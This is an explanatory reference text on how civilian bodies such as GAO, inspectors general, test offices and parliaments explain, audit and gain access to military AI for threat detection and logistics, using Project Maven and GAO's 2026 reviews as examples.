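# Explaining and auditing military AI for threat detection and logistics under civilian oversight

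## What the systems do and who oversees them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort through more data than their staff could read. In threat detection, software flags objects, tracks, messages or patterns that may signal hostile activity. In logistics, software forecasts which equipment will fail, which parts a unit will need and when its supplies will run low. Both are usually decision-support systems, whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes, such as whether to strike a building or ground an aircraft.

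In democracies, civilian oversight of these systems falls to legislatures, audit offices, inspectors general and independent test offices. They ask whether the software does what the armed forces claim and who is accountable when a wrong output contributes to a bad decision. They often lack full access to the model, the data or the operation. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) surveyed military software ranging from target recommendation to office chatbots and concluded that criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another. An overseer therefore first needs to know what a given system takes in, what it produces and who acts on its output.

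### Threat detection and Maven

The main American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner and withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Palantir, an American data-software company, then built the platform now called Maven Smart System. Maven's detection software finds and labels objects in imagery and video. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the audit office of the US Congress), says this helps commands locate objects and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The platform combines these detections with radar, infrared,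 signals intelligence and location data, drawn from more than 150 sources, according to Palantir.

Maven has spread quickly. Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, and linked the rise to the war with Iran. But Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in an article about a March 2026 memo, so the counts probably measure different things. In that memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. He also moved oversight of Maven from the agency that analyzes satellite imagery to the Pentagon's AI office, according to a Reuters story that Newsmax carried as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

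The Department of Defense also calls itself the Department of War. On November 13, 2026, it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office and its existing programs continue under the new name, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). A September executive order had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies, and the rules on responsible use are unchanged. Anyone searching official records from 2026 needs to use both the old and new names.

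In a simplified example of how an alert arises, a satellite photographs a stretch of desert road, and the image comes with a record of its time, place and sensor. A computer-vision model, trained on a large set of pictures in which people marked and named the objects, draws a box around anything that resembles a military object. It gives each box a label, such as "missile launcher", and a score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if tests have shown that, for example, about eight in ten boxes labelled "missile launcher" and scored at 0.8 contain one.

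The unit then sets the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. At 0.5, the software will miss fewer launchers than at 0.9, but it will also flag more fuel trucks. People have to choose the threshold because the choice depends on how many false alarms the staff can check and how bad a missed launcher would be.

Maven outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to Tom's Hardware. An analyst compares the flagged object with older images, intercepted signals or reports from the ground, then accepts the alert, rejects it or corrects the label. A commander then decides whether to keep watching, ask for another image or attack. At this stage, Maven can also propose which weapon to assign to each target.

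Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax. US strategy documents also leave decisions with military leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. These statements describe who holds authority, but an overseer still has to find out how much checking a person does before approving a target.

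A bad strike that began with an alert can result from a fault at any of these stages. The image may be out of date. The model may misclassify a fuel truck as a launcher, or somebody may have set the threshold too low for the number of analysts on shift. The list of protected sites may lack a clinic. Of these faults, only the misclassification is an error by the AI.

Threat-detection systems can also use data other than images. Lavender, an Israel Defense Forces system, combines phone and messaging records, social media connections and changes of residence into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Wood and colleagues note that public knowledge of it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The stages are much the same as in the satellite case, but the results are harder to verify. Whether a person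 belongs to an armed group is a matter of judgment, unlike whether a launcher is in an image, and a visit to the site may not settle it.

### Forecasting repairs and supplies

Logistics systems start from a force's own records. For a hydraulic pump on a transport aircraft, sensors record pressures, temperatures and loads, maintenance logs list past repairs, and stock records show how many spare pumps each depot holds and how long the manufacturer takes to deliver more. A model trained on past failures estimates the chance that the pump will fail in its next 50 flying hours, and a related forecast estimates how many pumps the squadron will need next quarter. The software turns these estimates into a recommendation to replace the pump at the next inspection and order six more. A planner accepts the recommendation, postpones it because the aircraft has to fly, or drops it because there is no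 spare.

The US Air Force does this kind of forecasting with its Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), but the US forces as a whole have been slow to adopt it. The Defense Department issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the department was spending $90 billion a year to keep ground systems, ships and aircraft ready, either by servicing them on a fixed schedule or by waiting until something broke. The services had pilot programs on some weapon systems but did not regularly use forecasts to decide when to replace parts, according to the passage quoted in Defense News's *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn’t the military using it more?* (2022).

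That finding is four years old, but officials still describe supply as the weaker side. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, told a conference in September 2026 that the department was very good at tactical uses of data but not at linking its supply records all the way back to procurement, Harper reported. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is now extending Maven to logistics, readiness and budgets, partly because the war with Iran showed that it lacked a good 90-day picture of its munitions stock. Because a forecast's accuracy matters little if planners ignore it, an auditor of logistics software has to check what planners ordered and repaired as well as what the model predicted.

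Errors in threat detection can do harm much faster than errors in logistics. A wrong detection can kill people within minutes of the alert. Wrong logistics forecasts accumulate until aircraft stand idle for lack of a part or a warehouse fills with parts that nobody needs. Logistics errors can also kill, when a component that the model rated healthy fails in flight, but there is more often time to notice bad forecasts and correct the model. Overseers of detection software therefore depend much more on testing before use and on records that survive the event.

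### Explaining a system and auditing it

In an audit, people independent of those who built or run the system examine evidence against stated standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "auditability" to mean a system's capacity to be audited in this way, which depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. After an incident, the most important part of auditability is traceability, the ability to follow a single output back to its inputs, the model version, the settings and the human actions around it.

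Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for an output in a form that its user or reviewer understands. Interpretability is a property of the model itself. A short decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, is interpretable because a person can read it and see how it reaches an answer. Nobody can do that with a deep neural network, because its answer depends on an enormous number of interacting numerical weights. Engineers instead construct explanations for it afterward, often by approximation.

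Authors and governments use terms such as "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, ties interpretability to what the human operators understand and explainability to a technical account of how the system reaches its decisions. She also separates internal transparency, or what a military's own operators can know about a system, from external transparency, or what anyone else can know. Militaries commit to internal transparency far more readily, so a ministry's promise of "transparent AI" may not give its parliament any right to information.

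A system can be auditable without being explainable. Suppose nobody can say why the network in the satellite example gave an object on the road a score of 0.83. If the force has kept the image, the model version, the threshold and the analyst's entries, an auditor can still run the image through the same model again and check that it gets the same score. The auditor can also count the model's mistakes on a set of images with known answers, and see who approved the alert and how quickly.

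A supply rule can be easy to explain even when its results cannot be audited. For example, a depot might order pumps whenever its stock falls below four. If it overwrites its stock figures every night and keeps no record of who lowered the threshold from six to four, an auditor cannot establish why it ran out of pumps in March.

Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be audited without being explainable, though explainability helps make an audit more effective. This suggests that an oversight body with limited bargaining power should request logs before explanations.

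### Why defense is a distinct case

Banks, hospitals and welfare agencies also use opaque models, and auditors have examined some of them. Military systems add difficulties that rarely occur together elsewhere.

Much of the evidence is secret. Marijan expects military AI to stay highly classified and thinks a thorough audit by outsiders is unlikely. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could use details of how a detector works to corrupt its data or interfere with its operation. That risk is a good reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an inspector with a security clearance.

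Suppliers also keep some information secret. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists concerns that members of Congress and others have raised about federal AI purchases, including whether the government obtains the data rights it needs and whether vendors train their models on flawed data. GAO also found that the Department of Defense and three other agencies did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, such as those about contract terms for data rights or testing. Stanley has said he would rather pay for a license than own the software, Defense One reported. A license may well be cheaper and quicker to update, but if the contract gives the department no right to see the training data or the supplier's test results, the department cannot pass them to an auditor. One platform can also depend on several companies. Maven, for example, has used Claude, a language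 model made by Anthropic, according to Newsmax.

It is also hard to tell whether the software was right. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but after an air strike, the attacking force may have no one on the ground to check what the building held. An alert that an analyst dismissed may never get a second look. Maintenance data have what Wood and colleagues describe as survivor bias. The worst failures tend to destroy the aircraft along with its data, so a model may learn least about them.

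Even a well-tested system may meet conditions absent from its training data. A detector trained on clear summer images may do badly in snow or smoke. An adversary that suspects what the software looks for can make this worse by building decoys, changing camouflage or moving at different hours. Logistics models have the same problem, though it is less obvious. In a war of attrition, as Wood and colleagues point out, commanders may choose to do only basic maintenance on vehicles they expect to lose soon, and a model trained on peacetime records could respond poorly to such an abrupt change.

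Time is also short. Defense One reports that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now see them within minutes, with the detections already marked. Harper reported that Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets the software had flagged before the strike, or how many it had flagged correctly. Tom's Hardware relays two further claims, that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour and that an Army corps has matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell with about 20 people. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations among themselves and reviewed them in an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The two claims may not describe the same operation, so this calculation only illustrates the pressure on a reviewer.

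Civilian AI law largely excludes the military. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation, logging and risk management for high-risk systems, but Article 2(3) exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If police also use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memoranda on the use and purchase of AI do not cover AI that is part of a "national security system". That legal category includes intelligence work and the command of forces, but excludes some routine business applications, including logistics. A tool for ordering spare parts may therefore fall under civilian rules that do not apply to a targeting tool.

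Unlike most federal agencies, the Department of Defense also does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, according to GAO. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses as of February 2026. For its work on acquisitions, GAO had consulted a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities. Tom's Hardware cites a count of more than 685 AI projects tied to weapon systems. Each count uses a different definition, and outsiders cannot reconcile them without a public list.

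### The oversight bodies

An oversight body is a civilian institution that reviews the armed forces and is either outside the military chain of command or independent of it by law. Several kinds exist, and their legal powers vary a good deal between countries. Each kind would ask a different question about a system like Maven.

Legislatures decide whether to fund military AI and under what conditions. Their committees question ministers, officers and companies, and can assign work to other bodies. They also hear from interested parties. In 2024, for example, Palantir's chief technology officer asked members of the House Armed Services Committee for more Maven funding and put the number of users in the tens of thousands, according to Newsmax. A committee cannot easily judge such a request if its only information about how well a system performs comes from the supplier and the department.

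Audit offices supply some of what the committees lack. GAO in the United States and the National Audit Office in Britain examine whether a department follows its own rules and gets value for its spending, and they report to the legislature. Inspectors general work inside a department, under laws that protect their independence, and investigate waste, misconduct and particular failures. An inspector general would be a natural choice to investigate what went wrong in a single strike, while an audit office would more often examine whether the department has a sound process for all strikes.

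Independent test offices evaluate performance. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses whether major systems work in realistic conditions when operated by the kind of troops who will use them. For a detector, this means finding out how often it errs in bad weather or against decoys. Some democracies have other oversight institutions, such as Germany's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, who takes complaints from soldiers and reports to the Bundestag. A maintainer who thinks the forecasting software is grounding the wrong aircraft can therefore complain outside the chain of command.

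The Pentagon's AI office does not belong on this list, although its duties include oversight. According to GAO, it has the main responsibility for developing and deploying AI across the department and for overseeing how the department carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. It has also been in charge of Maven since March. It can do useful internal checks and will see things that no outsider sees. But Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as independent, and that organizations rarely share the results.

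GAO wrote its October report after a Senate committee asked it to review how the department was implementing and overseeing that policy. GAO found that the AI office had supported the policy since 2022 but had trouble with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office define roles and meeting schedules for the forum that handles such issues. It also asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on similar AI matters.

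## Choosing the standards to audit against

An auditor who reports that a military AI system falls short has to name the standard it fails to meet. American government auditors build a finding from four elements. The criterion is the rule or expectation that applies, and the condition is what the auditor found in practice. The cause is the reason they differ, and the effect is the harm or risk that results.

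GAO's April 2026 finding on lessons from agencies' AI purchases has all four elements. The criterion was the White House budget office's statement that agencies should share such lessons through a common online repository. The condition was that the Department of Defense and three other agencies were not prepared to do so, and the cause was that their policies did not require them to collect the lessons. The effect was that agencies were missing chances to reuse good contract terms and avoid old mistakes, according to HSToday's *GAO: Agencies Must Strengthen AI Procurement Practices*. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed. Because GAO identified the cause, anyone can later check the fix by reading the new policy.

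Vague criteria make an audit much harder. Under the Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles, its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. If an auditor writes that Maven is "not traceable enough", the program office can answer that it is, and neither side can prove the other wrong. The auditor first has to turn the principle into questions with observable answers. It helps to agree on these with the department before collecting evidence, so that nobody can change the standard for passing afterward.

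Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and there should be "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". An auditor could draw four questions from this principle for the detector in the satellite example.

| Question | Evidence to request | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
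| Do the analysts understand the detector's limits? | Interviews with a sample of analysts, compared with the test report | Analysts cannot explain what a score of 0.8 means or name conditions in which the detector does badly |
| Where did the training images come from? | Records of the source, date and labelling of each batch | Neither the supplier nor the program office can account for part of the set |
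| Did anyone test the version now in use? | Version numbers in the test report and on the live system | The numbers differ and no later test exists |
| Can an outsider follow an alert back to its inputs and settings? | Thirty alerts that the auditor picks at random | The unit cannot produce the image, model version or threshold for one or more of them |

Suppose the condition is that the unit cannot give the model version for 11 of the 30 alerts. The cause might be that the supplier updates the model overnight and the log has no field for the version. The effect is that when the detector labels a fuel truck as a launcher, nobody can tell whether the supplier has already fixed the fault.

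The department could still object to this finding because the principle covers methods, data sources and design documents but doesn't mention records of individual alerts. An auditor who faults a unit for missing logs has a stronger case if they can cite a contract clause or a written requirement for that program.

### Which American standards bind

The Secretary of Defense adopted the ethical principles in a February 2020 memorandum. In May 2021, the deputy secretary reaffirmed them in a second memorandum and added six "tenets" for carrying them out, as GAO recounts. The tenets cover governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, product life cycles, validating requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. They are somewhat more concrete than the principles and, for example, encourage real-time monitoring of systems in use.

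However, the tenets are not strict rules. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October review, said that the 2021 document was a memo and "not a department instruction", although the department had signaled that its staff should implement it. An auditor can therefore report that a project departs from the tenets, but would have trouble calling the departure a violation.

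The department's 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, is easier to audit. It divides the work into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and processes, and assigns them to particular offices. An auditor can ask the responsible office whether it has finished and ask to see the result. But completing all 64 would show only that the department had tools and processes for responsible AI, not that any given detector works.

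Under this plan, according to GAO, the central AI office issues guidance, while the military services and defense agencies, which the department calls components, carry it out and find the staff to do so. An audit of one system therefore has to reach the component that runs it. At a May 2025 hearing, Representative Don Bacon said that the department had plenty of leading officials but that it was often unclear who was responsible for what, Military Times reported.

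Directive 3000.09 binds the armed forces, but it governs only autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, which leaves out most of the software this reference covers. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, in addition to a legal review.

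Maven recommends targets to a person who then decides, and a forecast of pump failures selects no targets. Most decision-support and logistics tools therefore fall outside the directive. Whether the directive covers a model depends on where a force installs it. A detection model on an analyst's screen is outside the directive, but the same model would be covered if a missile used it to pick its own target.

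The department reissued the directive in January 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Anyone auditing an event from this period needs the version that was in force on the day of the event.

President Trump's NSPM-11 also rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, along with its associated guidance, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). Older audits and articles still cite those earlier rules. A companion framework to NSM-25 told agencies to assess the risks of "high-impact" AI uses and keep an inventory of them, which gave auditors specific documents to ask for. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is dated June 5, 2026, although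 *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives June 6.

The four pillars of NSPM-11 are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. According to Edwards's summary, the assurance pillar says agencies must ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that fielded systems should preserve clear lines of accountability. Klare sees the memorandum as part of a more cautious turn by an administration that had at first given AI companies a fair amount of freedom. For an auditor, "steerable" has the same weakness as "traceable" and must likewise be translated into questions.

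The department's own AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed. It calls for an "AI first" force, sets new development timelines and directs the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. According to GAO, it also clarifies that Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy lists what a supplier forbids customers to do with its model.

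This changes which criteria an auditor can use. Once a supplier's limits are written into a contract, they bind the department, and an auditor can check whether it kept to them. If the department buys only models without such limits, the auditor can use only the law and the department's own policies. The strategy also puts this clause under the heading of Responsible AI, so a contract term that an auditor might have counted as a safeguard in 2021 could count as a departure from Responsible AI in 2026.

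EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that the strategy directed the AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with it, so more changes may follow. The strategy is itself a memorandum, but it is newer than the tenets and comes from the secretary rather than the deputy, so officials will probably follow it if the two conflict.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended this order of priorities in a January speech. He said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology does not think the military has to choose. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, since operators learn from good testing what a system can and cannot do. His argument is strongest for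 testing, which a commander would want anyway. It is weaker for records that serve mainly an outside reviewer, because these take up the unit's time and may not help it in the field.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's Ministry of Defence has made more of its expectations mandatory. Its Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), includes a directive that requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and record how they will manage them. An auditor can ask for that assessment and record a finding if a project has none.

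NATO's six principles of responsible use, which its members adopted in 2021, are closer to the American principles of 2020. One combines explainability with traceability. It says AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent, and it mentions verification and validation by NATO or its member states, but it doesn't list the documents a member has to keep. The principles may still be useful when several countries share a system, as they do at NATO's operational command, which bought a version of Maven in 2025. An auditor from one country can then cite a text that all the others have accepted.

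Australia issued a defense AI policy in March 2026. Auditors there can test it the same way as the British and NATO texts, by looking for passages that name a record, who must produce it and when it is due. A passage with none of these gives auditors little more to check than the word "traceable" does.

### Two methods for doing the audit

Standards supply the criteria, but auditors also need a method for covering the whole system. GAO published its AI accountability framework in 2021 after consulting experts in government, industry and nonprofit groups (Martin, 2021, *GAO Develops Framework to Guide AI Accountability*). The framework's four parts are governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each part lists practices that an agency should follow, with questions for an auditor to ask and procedures for checking the answers.

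For the pump forecasts, governance would cover who may change the model and who answers for its results. Under data, the auditor would check whether the maintenance logs are complete and suit the purpose. Under performance, the auditor would compare the forecasts with the failures that occurred. Monitoring would cover what happens later, such as whether anyone would notice if the forecasts got worse after the squadron moved from a temperate base to a desert.

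The Defense Department included the framework's principles in its 2023 AI strategy and in directions to its components, and GAO accepted this as meeting an earlier recommendation. The department therefore can't easily dismiss the framework as something imposed from outside when an auditor applies it, though its 2026 strategy puts more emphasis on speed.

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a more technical guide, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, first published in 2020. It covers a model's life cycle, from project management through data and development to use and evaluation. For each stage, it describes typical risks and suggests which documents to request and which people to interview, such as the project's data scientist or its users. The guide is meant for public auditors in general and assumes they have access to the data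 and documentation, which a military auditor may have to negotiate.

The two methods work well together. GAO's framework is better suited to judging whether managers have a sound process, and a reviewer without much technical training can apply much of it. The European guide is more useful for testing whether a particular model does what its developers claim. For example, an auditor following it would check whether images used to train the detector were also in its test set, which would inflate the results.

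### GAO's October 2026 review

GAO's report of October 14, 2026 is the fullest public attempt so far to compare military AI projects with the department's own standards. GAO surveyed ten components about one AI use case each. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the report, lists them as the five military services within the department, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The cases included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out multistep tasks with little supervision.

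The answers on governance were the most favorable. EconoTimes reported that every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its case. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

Four officials told GAO that the requirements for their projects were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", as KJZZ quotes the report. EconoTimes instead writes that no requirements matched the tenets in these four cases. The requirements may conflict with the tenets, or they may not address them at all. Either way, a contractor could meet every requirement without doing anything the tenets describe.

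Six officials said that their teams had "identified risk(s)" with using the system "in an operational environment", and four said that theirs had not. An auditor should probably start with those four teams, because any system that operates near combat carries some risk, and a team that has found none may not have looked.

Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three answered that they "don't know". Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, KJZZ reported, so a few of these gaps may close before anyone uses the systems.

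GAO also found that, at the department level, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were incomplete as of April 2026. A 2023 memo had authorized ten positions for the AI office's Responsible AI Division, including an ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In August 2025, the deputy secretary had moved the AI office under the department's research and engineering chief. The office's head had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

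The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO they had run into difficulties during that time that collaboration could have eased. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter, and GAO warned that it was "at risk of lapsing again", Military Times reported.

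GAO recommended that the AI office issue a charter for the council and deal with its staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. By October 22, it had done neither, a GAO representative told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried.

Agreement has not always led to action. GAO had earlier recommended that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the department partially agreed. In August 2024, it sent GAO a plan to finish assigning codes to AI jobs by September 2026. A year later, GAO had received no further information. GAO now wants Congress to consider making this and other older recommendations mandatory. An auditor should therefore ask for a date and a named official along with the agreement.

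The ten cases do not represent the whole department. They are less than 3 percent of the 378 uses reported by February 2026, and officials believed the true total was higher, according to EconoTimes. GAO cautioned that the results cannot show how common these problems are. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but the survey answers do not show how projects have responded to the push for speed.

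A survey can reliably establish what officials say and what they know. That three officials did not know about monitoring is good evidence that no clear plan had reached them. Officials also have little reason to invent shortcomings in their own projects, so their unfavorable answers are more believable than their favorable ones. But when seven officials say that monitoring will happen, they are stating an intention. An oversight body that exists "in guidance" may not meet, and the department's own council went months without meeting.

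To confirm the answers, an auditor would need the documents behind them, including the written requirements, the list of risks with the action taken on each, and several months of monitoring results. Even then, the auditor would know only that the project had followed its process, and would still need to test the detector to find out how many launchers it misses.

Some answers suggest these documents will be hard to get. Bot Mutiny reported a Marine Corps response saying that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force response said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

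## What oversight bodies can see, publish and enforce

American auditors have much stronger legal powers over the Department of Defense than over its suppliers. The department's contract with a supplier therefore largely determines what auditors can learn about a commercial model.

### Legal powers in the United States

GAO has a broad right to see federal records. Under section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, agencies must give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the information that GAO requires about their duties, activities and finances. If an agency does not provide a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can send a written request to the agency head, who has 20 days to respond and must explain any refusal. GAO may then report the refusal to the President, the White House budget director, the Attorney General,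 the agency head and Congress. It can sue in the federal district court in Washington 20 days after that report, which is at least 40 days after the written request.

GAO cannot sue to obtain records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. The President or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying both that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations and that the record falls under the freedom of information law's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement. They cannot delegate this decision and must explain it in full.

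Classification is not on this list, so a "secret" marking on a test report does not by itself block GAO's request. The intelligence exception could matter a good deal for Maven, which draws on signals intelligence. Where an exception applies, the agency must still provide information, but GAO cannot ask a court to enforce that duty.

The defense secretary can stop some of the work of the Pentagon's inspector general. Section 408 of title 5, the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, covers audits, investigations and subpoenas that need access to any of five kinds of information:

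- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- national security criminal investigations by other parts of the department
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The secretary may forbid the inspector general to begin or finish such work after determining that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The inspector general then has 30 days to notify congressional committees, including the armed services committees of both chambers, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons. An investigation of a strike that began with a Maven alert would almost certainly involve operational plans or intelligence. An investigation of pump forecasts usually would not, so the secretary can block fewer investigations in logistics.

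Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses from the department and its suppliers. In practice the majority party controls this power. Defying a subpoena is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to charge officials who withhold records because the President claims executive privilege. A separate law lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that law largely excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity.

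A committee can also assign the work to GAO. Section 717 of title 31 requires GAO to evaluate a program when either chamber orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. GAO can also start one on its own initiative.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the National Audit Office access, at all reasonable times, to documents reasonably required for a value-for-money examination. This right covers only documents that the department under examination holds or controls. A supplier's own test data may fall outside it unless the Ministry of Defence has a contractual right to them. The act also prevents the office from questioning the merits of policy objectives. For example, the office could report that a detector missed half the launchers in a trial, but it could not recommend that Britain stop buying detectors.

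The House of Commons Defence Committee can send for "persons, papers and records", but it has no practical way to make a minister hand over a classified file. The full House can order the government to produce papers, though a government with a majority can usually defeat the motion.

Germany gives the parliamentary minority more power. Under Article 45a of its constitution, the Bundestag's defense committee has the powers of a committee of inquiry, and a quarter of its members can require it to investigate a particular matter. The committee can call witnesses and demand files under rules adapted from criminal procedure, and the opposition can challenge a refusal in the Federal Constitutional Court. The committee used these powers after a German officer ordered an airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2009, and again in 2013 to investigate Euro Hawk, a failed surveillance drone program.

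The government can still withhold some files, for example to protect the security of the state. The constitution exempts defense inquiries from the rule that inquiry committees take evidence in public. The committee can therefore hear classified testimony more easily, but the public may learn little from it.

### From finding a system to examining its model

An auditor first has to know that a system exists. In March 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities, which officials said they would address in later phases. For its 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO could pick civilian cases from public inventories and news reports, but for the defense cases it needed the Pentagon's classified list, which journalists and academics can't see.

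The people who keep the AI inventory may not know about every system. GAO describes how the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, bought software for tracking equipment maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that was not in the requirements. A military depot could acquire a forecasting feature the same way, without anyone recording it as an AI purchase.

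For some highly secret programs, federal law lets the defense secretary limit certain information to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. Everyone else has to rely on budget documents, contract notices and suppliers' publicity, which can often show that a program exists and roughly what it costs, but seldom how well it works.

Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, but their staff and GAO's auditors need security clearances, and even then the agency that owns the information can say they have no need to know it. GAO staff face the same legal penalties for unauthorized disclosure as the agency's own employees, which weakens the argument that sharing with them is unusually risky. Without clearance, an auditor can still compare published policies with budgets and staffing, which may show that an office is short of staff but not whether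 its detector works.

A cleared auditor can then ask for the program's documents. The department may refuse on the legal grounds above, or the documents may not exist. If a procedure was never written down, the auditor can only interview the people who remember it. In January 2022, the inspector general reported on four contracts and one cooperative agreement for Maven. According to the trade site MeriTalk, officials had monitored them in line with procurement rules but had not documented their metrics, processes and procedures. The inspector general warned of lapses as the program grew and its staff changed.

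Maven officials later gave GAO a less favorable account of the early contracts. They said the department had funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly, so officials could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliverables they needed. Both accounts can be true, because officials can follow every monitoring rule even when a contract sets few requirements.

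Documents can show that a test took place. To check its result, an auditor needs a working copy of the system, with the same version and settings as the one tested. The program office may refuse to provide one because it lacks time or a spare secure computer, and the supplier may refuse because its license does not allow outside testing. The auditor could then ask to watch the department run the system on a sealed set of images. If that is not possible either, the auditor can check the calculations in the test report and whether the test method was reasonable.

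An auditor can assemble pictures of launchers and fuel trucks, run the working copy on them, and measure how often the detector confuses the two. But to examine a particular alert, the auditor also needs the records behind it. These may be split between the unit and an intelligence agency, and an ally that supplied an image may have forbidden the Pentagon to share it. Maintenance records are generally less sensitive, so an auditor of the pump forecasts can expect fewer refusals.

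Auditors usually have the most trouble getting material that the supplier keeps, including the model's training data, development records and weights. GAO can subpoena an outside company only for records that a law or the company's own agreement already gives GAO access to. Without the supplier's material, an auditor can still measure how often the model is wrong, since that requires only a working copy and test data. But the auditor may not be able to find out why the model fails in snow, for example, or whether the supplier trained it on the test images.

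### Contract terms that give access

For its April 2026 report, GAO analyzed 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI purchases. Four of the purchases were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, an Army targeting aid for combat vehicles, and Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had found it hard to settle who owned the data and intellectual property. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they do not show how common this problem is across the government.

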